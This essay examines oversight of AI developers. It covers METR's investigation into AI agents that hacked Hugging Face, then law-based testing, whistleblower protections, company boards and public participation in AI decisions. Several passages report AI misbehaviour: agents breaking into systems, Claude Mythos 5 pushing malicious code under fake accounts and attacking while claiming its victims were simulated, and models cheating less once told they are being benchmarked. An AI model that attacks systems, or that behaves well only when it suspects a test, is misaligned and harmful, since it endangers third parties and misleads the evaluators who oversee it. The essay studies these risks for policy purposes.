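### One investigation from contract to publication

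METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the terms of outside testing in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so the investigation was not a pre-release test. But anyone who wants to examine a company's model has to settle the same terms.

OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of their investigation on 29 July 2026. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also lists what the agreement left out: whether the attack was part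 of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then went to OpenAI's offices for what they expected to be two days. Their first two reports to the company raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back after each one, so they spent six days there. Their collection of transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too.

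The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, because a single one often ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. METR took no fee, following its usual policy, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

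OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could describe the terms of the agreement and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important, except where the report notes it. The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account in advance, and the agreement did not cover checking it.

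### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR answered all seven questions, at least provisionally, and gave readers ways to judge the answers. For example, it picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

But a government deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume its tests would mainly want to know whether the safeguards now worked, and METR had no right to examine them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) still called the exercise an excellent precedent.

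METR depends on good relations with developers. It wrote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In a comment about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. This seems too harsh on the findings, since METR published its methods and got more data when it pointed out gaps, but it is a fair criticism of the scope, which OpenAI could limit to questions it was willing to have answered.

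The same reader wanted investigators to have the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board. After a plane crash, the board has the legal power to demand records, and it can choose its own questions and publish its own conclusions. It can't ground an aircraft, but airlines and regulators usually act on its recommendations. In the terms used earlier for critics, the board has access and a strong voice but no veto.

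### What followed

Anthropic found three of Claude's four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, it noticed a set that this search had missed, and found the fourth break-in there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as serious.

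In September both companies promised evaluators continuing access. By late October OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when replaying the records. It is hard to tell how much METR contributed to any of this, because the attack alone gave OpenAI plenty of reason to act.

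### Invitation, legal duty and the power to refuse

| | Testing by invitation | Testing required by law | Approval by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR at OpenAI | Audits in a draft US bill | New drugs in the United States |
| Who sets the questions | Developer and tester | Lawmakers or an agency | Regulator |
| Can the developer keep testers out? | Yes | Not legally | Only by not selling the product |
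| After a bad result | Developer decides what to do | Depends on the law | Regulator can refuse |

A Republican and a Democrat in the House published the draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI has endorsed a separate plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A company that already invites outside testers would lose little under a law that requires its rivals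 to do the same.

A legal duty gives auditors access, but auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may still want to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy this by having an agency assign the testers and pay them from a levy on developers.

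Giving reviewers the power to refuse approval shifts the burden of proof to the applicant. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She could withhold approval without proving the drug was dangerous, and she kept asking for better evidence of safety until, in late 1961, doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The same caution has also kept useful medicines from American patients for years.

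Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but no comparable trial can establish that a general-purpose model is safe. An AI regulator might therefore refuse everything or get used to approving everything. A veto over sales also would not have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to sell. The European Commission's existing power is narrower than a veto, since it can order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market but developers don't need its approval to release one.

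### When the model suspects a test

All three arrangements depend on tests, and the UN panel warned that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

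The figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those cases. But if it misbehaved 1% of the time when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did, 1,000 trials would include only 40 in which it might misbehave. The testers would then have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

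Anthropic studies models' awareness of being tested by examining their inner workings. It found that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being tested.

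A failed test is a better reason to delay a release than a passed test is to approve one, because bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the victims of its attacks were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

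### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see what a model does outside formal tests, but their employer can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify the information involved.

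The researchers dispute this. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

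OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the company for METR, had disappearing messages turned on. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Constantin reports that the House Democrats asked the company what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

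Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can break a rule about how to communicate without revealing a secret. But Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers fear a chilling effect on other staff, and that effect doesn't depend on who is right. Employees who can't tell which conversations with evaluators could get them fired will probably talk to evaluators less.

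Staff who raise concerns through approved channels can still be ignored, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. According to the lawmakers' letter, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The ignored warning is arguably better evidence of those risks, because nobody accuses those two employees of leaking.

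### What whistleblower laws cover

Ordinary American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. Employees have also had financial reasons to keep quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue for laws written specifically for AI.

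| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the matter |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority |
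| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | AI employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Government bodies or managers |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who foresaw a smaller attack might have no protection for reporting it. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In the EU, staff can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but someone working in San Francisco would mostly have to rely on American law.

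The federal bill would fill much of that gap, because its protections don't depend on a broken law or a catastrophe. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August, and it was still working on the defence bill in early December.

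None of these laws clearly protects staff who report concerns to a private evaluator such as METR. If lawmakers want outside testing to work, they could add approved evaluators to the list of people to whom staff may safely report.

### Boards, committees and trusts

A warning is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's board has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined in late 2025 to say whether it had ever done so, and the company has not announced such a case.

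OpenAI's board used its greatest power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute shows that a legal power can have little effect if employees and investors refuse to accept its use, although it was not about blocking a particular model.

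The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. They can elect a majority of the board. They can't block a model themselves, and they aren't publicly known to have made the directors block one. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Google DeepMind relies mainly on internal councils, whose members owe their positions to the company.

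A committee without formal power can change a decision if its members are willing to resign. Axon, an American maker of police equipment, had an outside ethics board that could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers, which most of the board had opposed. Nine members resigned publicly and Axon paused the project, though the board could use this form of pressure only once.

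### What research says about dissent

Experiments suggest that a single dissenter can make others less likely to go along with a majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing several actors all give the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, participants gave in to the majority only about a quarter as often. An employee with doubts about a launch may be more willing to speak up if a colleague already has, which is one reason to worry about dismissing three dissenters at once.

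A company could instead assign someone to argue the other side. In a 1986 study of 120 business students, David Schweiger and colleagues compared ways of making group decisions. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. A company could lose this advantage if it drops the practice because people dislike it.

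Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that people thought of more and better solutions after hearing someone who held a minority view than after hearing someone assigned to argue it. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly found that genuine dissent did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice.

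These experiments lasted only hours and the participants had little to lose, so they can't show how executives behave when a product launch and billions of dollars are at stake. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't replace a real sceptic with a colleague pretending to be one.

### Leaks, delay and critics with an agenda

Companies have good reasons to limit testers' access. A rival could save months by learning how a leading model was trained, and someone who stole its weights could remove the safeguards. Testers rarely need to leave with the training details or the weights. METR worked on OpenAI's premises and gave the company a fuller report than the public got. A written rule about what staff may tell a named evaluator would protect secrets and prevent later disputes over what staff were allowed to share.

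METR's investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, which is a serious delay in such a close race. Testers can save time by starting on unfinished versions of a model. A law that made every developer wait would leave their order roughly unchanged, whereas a company that is alone in inviting thorough testing loses time to its competitors. Neither remedy helps against a foreign rival that doesn't test.

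Some critics depend on the company they are meant to judge. Employees often own its shares, and an outside evaluator that takes no money from the company may still need to be invited back. Assigning testers to companies, paying them from a common fund and giving them a legal right of access would reduce this problem. But testers would then depend partly on a government, which may want its own country's leading AI company to beat foreign rivals.

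Other critics would reject any advanced model. Because executives can predict their verdict, it doesn't help anyone judge whether this model is more dangerous than the last one, and giving such critics a veto would amount to banning advanced models without a vote. But a fault they find is as real as one found by an enthusiast, provided that others can reproduce it. A developer could let these critics look for faults and publish what they find, while someone else decides whether to release the model, using criteria set before testing began.

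## Giving the public and affected groups a say

Testers and employees can influence AI development because of what they know. Most of the public knows far less but also bears the risks, and some people could lose their jobs. Fifty years ago, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, ran one of the best tests of whether ordinary people can judge a risky technology.

### The Cambridge gene-splicing board

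Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria, and in the 1970s some biologists feared it could create new diseases. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the danger. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that they debated how the research should proceed and mostly left aside whether it should. Under their approach, riskier experiments required stricter precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, drew on this approach for guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure. Neither the meeting nor the guidelines gave people living near a laboratory any part in the decision.

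When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it advertised a public meeting about the "renovation" in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local newspaper's cover story and called hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and it later extended the moratorium by three months.

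The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infections. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, an academic sympathetic to critics of the research. The board had nine members, including the city's health commissioner, who chaired it. Sullivan had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to fight over the neutral ones. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided and most had fixed opinions. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports.

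The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt" and left the philosophical questions about genetic engineering to others. In December they unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions.

On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban, as The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports, and then turned the board's recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required:

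- safety training and a written manual for each institution;
- weakened bacteria for all P3 experiments;
- attempts to check whether the bacteria had survived in laboratory workers, and reports to the city of unusual illnesses;
- at least one community member from outside on each institution's safety committee;
- a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories.

The city banned experiments that required containment above the P3 level. It could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Unlike the NIH guidelines, which bound only researchers with federal funding, the ordinance applied to everyone in the city.

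The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. But the rules slowed some scientists down. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready, and David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed.

When biotechnology companies arrived a few years later, however, some preferred Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty nearby. Biogen, one of the first, chose the city in 1980 partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Biogen's inquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. The council revived the board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*) and passed a revised ordinance the next year. By 2024, the Boston area had 90 communities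 with such rules and the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of those companies anyway, but the rules clearly didn't drive them away.

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be much safer than people feared, so the extra precautions may have prevented few accidents. Even so, the board showed that people without research training can understand a technical dispute well enough to reach a sensible decision. It had a narrow question, plenty of time and a council that could enforce its answer, and the riskiest research stopped while it worked.

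### Methods for involving people in AI

Companies and governments have four main ways to involve people who are neither developers nor specialists.

| Method | Who takes part | Information and discussion | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population | Several weekends with experts and advocates | Recommendations to a government, which can usually ignore them |
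| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred | Balanced briefing papers, small groups and questions to experts, with the same survey before and after | Shows decision-makers what people think once informed |
| Public input on model rules | Often about 1,000 people online | Little briefing, and little or no discussion | The developer decides which views become rules |
| Seats for affected groups | People chosen by a union, profession or patients' group | Regular meetings and documents, often confidential | Anything from advice to a vote |

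Ireland's assembly on abortion was unusually closely tied to a decision. In 2017, after five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in 2018 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The 99 members could not change the law, but they showed politicians that a reform many had avoided could win public support.

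In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. Participants could learn about the subject and change their minds, which an ordinary survey doesn't allow. But Meta had no obligation to follow the results.

Seats for affected groups can carry real power. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. However, the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. AI developers have nothing similar for the illustrators, translators or call-centre workers whose jobs their products may replace.

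### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Anthropic had already written its own list of principles, called a constitution, and was training its models to use it to criticise and revise their own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced that list with one based on public input.

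The participants roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then selected statements with broad support, merged similar ones, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on those principles.

Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements that every group supported. They scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group contains 70% of participants and another contains 30%. If 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one support a statement, it has almost 70% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42, although fewer people support it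 in total.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each version. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, disability and religion.

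*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the majority's principles would govern everyone. The scoring method partly addresses that objection, but it gives little protection to a minority too small to form its own group, such as people with a rare disability. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the public's ideas from that of the researchers' editing. *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

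The public model was a research project, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed parts of it where they disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the level of agreement as 80% and says the changes affected the rules on political content. The participants came from more than 50 countries, an average of roughly 20 per country, which is far too few to show what people in any one country want.

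According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also published the data, so outsiders can look for views it overlooked. A new sentence in the Spec doesn't prove that ChatGPT behaves differently, which would require comparing its answers before and after the change.

### A profession objects

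In 2026, mathematicians tested how far a well-organised group could influence a developer. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) complained that mathematicians had a recognised role in public policy but none in the corporate decisions that were changing their field. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September a new internal model at the company had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

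On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their subject. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that a famous problem matters mainly because people learn new ideas by solving it, then explain those ideas, simplify them and teach them to students. They said companies were rushing to announce solutions without properly crediting earlier work, and were leaving others to make sense of the results. One signer, Tao (2026), regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the group had not had time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done over eight months.

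Some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are also too long for one person to absorb (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Gowers, a Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter (*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026). But nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

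OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment, publish their advice and have no power over any company. When they asked other mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results, they received more than 600 replies.

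AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September, and a week later OpenAI published results on 372 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the advice with the release, using figures from OpenAI and from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
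|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Publish in an archive that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, but was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 results |
| Let a computer check the proofs where possible | Provided complete checks for 42% |
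| Disclose how many problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Fund work to help people understand the results, with independent bodies distributing the money | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) saw the release as a rejection of AGMAI's main request. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. By contrast, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard later that month favoured partnerships, as long as the mathematical community guided them, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

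OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. The next day, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a statement from AGMAI, which said it respected those experts but wanted everyone to have the same access and saw no scientific reason for further delay.

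The mathematicians therefore gained some influence within weeks, but only over how OpenAI published its results. They were in an unusually strong position because OpenAI wanted their approval. Praise from leading mathematicians is good evidence of a model's ability. A call-centre worker's opinion has no such value to a company, so voluntary arrangements will probably serve less prestigious groups worse.

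### Evidence that participation helps

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. Thomas Beierle reviewed 239 cases of public involvement in American environmental decisions in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002). In most of the cases with enough information to judge, participants improved the decision, for example by contributing facts or ideas that officials lacked. In a 2023 study of 305 cases from Western democracies, Jens Newig and colleagues found that decisions tended to protect the environment more when participants had more power over them.

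These studies have two large weaknesses. First, researchers may write more often about processes that succeeded, and officials may share power mainly when agreement is already likely. Second, a stronger environmental rule is not always better once its costs are included.

Benjamin Olken avoided the selection problem with an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, published in 2010. He randomly assigned villages to choose local projects, such as roads or wells, either by a direct vote or at the usual meetings. Villagers were much more satisfied with a direct vote, but the two methods mostly led to similar projects. Participation can make people accept a decision without changing it much. This is useful when the decision is good, but a company could also use it to win acceptance for a bad one.

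Deliberation changes opinions. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss issues including immigration and taxes. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that didn't attend. But that doesn't show their new opinions were wiser, and the weekend is only a rough guide to how deliberation would work for a decision about a secret AI model.

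### Token consultation and organised groups

Critics of participation worry that companies will consult people, publicise the consultation and carry on as before. Governments have done this too. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

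In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity and knew they might ignore its advice. He joined anyway because, he argued, mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to explain what a good one would look like. A reader replied that OpenAI could easily have hired academics if it had wanted to meet academic standards. Both views gained some support in October, when OpenAI followed part of the group's advice but ignored the most demanding part.

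A developer can make its consultation more credible by stating beforehand which decision is still open, letting someone else run the process, and publishing its reasons for rejecting any proposal. People invited to take part could reasonably refuse if the developer won't tell them which decision is still open.

Organised groups can also dominate a consultation. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed nearly 500 studies of participatory development projects for the World Bank in 2013 and found that participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. AGMAI's 600 replies came from people who chose to answer, so they may not represent mathematicians in general. Selecting participants by lottery reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly invited 30,000 households, and only about 1,750 people volunteered.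 From these they chose 110 who matched the population by age, education and concern about climate change, but people willing to give up several weekends may still differ from everyone else.

Affected groups also have their own interests. A translators' union, for example, might oppose a system that would let many more patients talk to their doctors. Sullivan's approach in Cambridge handles this fairly well, because it lets groups with a stake give evidence but leaves the decision to residents without one.

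### Expertise and people in other countries

The Cambridge board relied on experts for the facts and then judged whether the precautions were good enough. An AI panel could do the same with the results of expert testers, so lay members, who can't design a test for deception in an AI model, wouldn't have to. But the panel's job would be harder than the board's, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the testers may disagree about what it means. Without a legal right to see documents and a staff to explain them, the panel would depend on the company it was judging.

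AI researchers may know more than other people about the size of the risk, but they have no special authority over how much danger others should accept in return for faster medical research.

A panel that represents one country fairly can still be unfair to people elsewhere. Only Americans took part in Anthropic's experiment, although people in other countries use its models too. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose its 100 members by a lottery weighted by population. With that method, China and India together would get about 35 of 100 seats and the United States about four. The US government would almost certainly refuse to let such a body judge American companies. It might tolerate a global panel that only advised, or a national one that had to hear witnesses from abroad.

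Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving models different rules in different countries, for instance on political jokes, but this doesn't work for the risk that a model escapes human control.

### How a model behaves and whether anyone builds it

The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a model should behave, but not whether the company should train a more powerful one. Both questions matter, but a good answer to the first can distract people from the second. For example, a chatbot that treats disabled users better is an improvement, but it may also make people more comfortable with a developer whose next model they would otherwise have wanted to stop.

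Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on 16 September that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). The Royal Society can publicise that concern but can't make a developer slow down.

To give the public a say over development, a government would have to stop a particular project, ask a panel to examine it and act on the panel's answer, roughly as Cambridge did. A company that waited alone through four months of hearings could lose its lead, so a law or treaty would have to impose the same wait on its rivals.

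A town that refuses permission for a data centre has less influence than Cambridge had. Biogen accepted the city's rules because its scientists wanted to work near Harvard and MIT, whereas an AI developer can usually build elsewhere.
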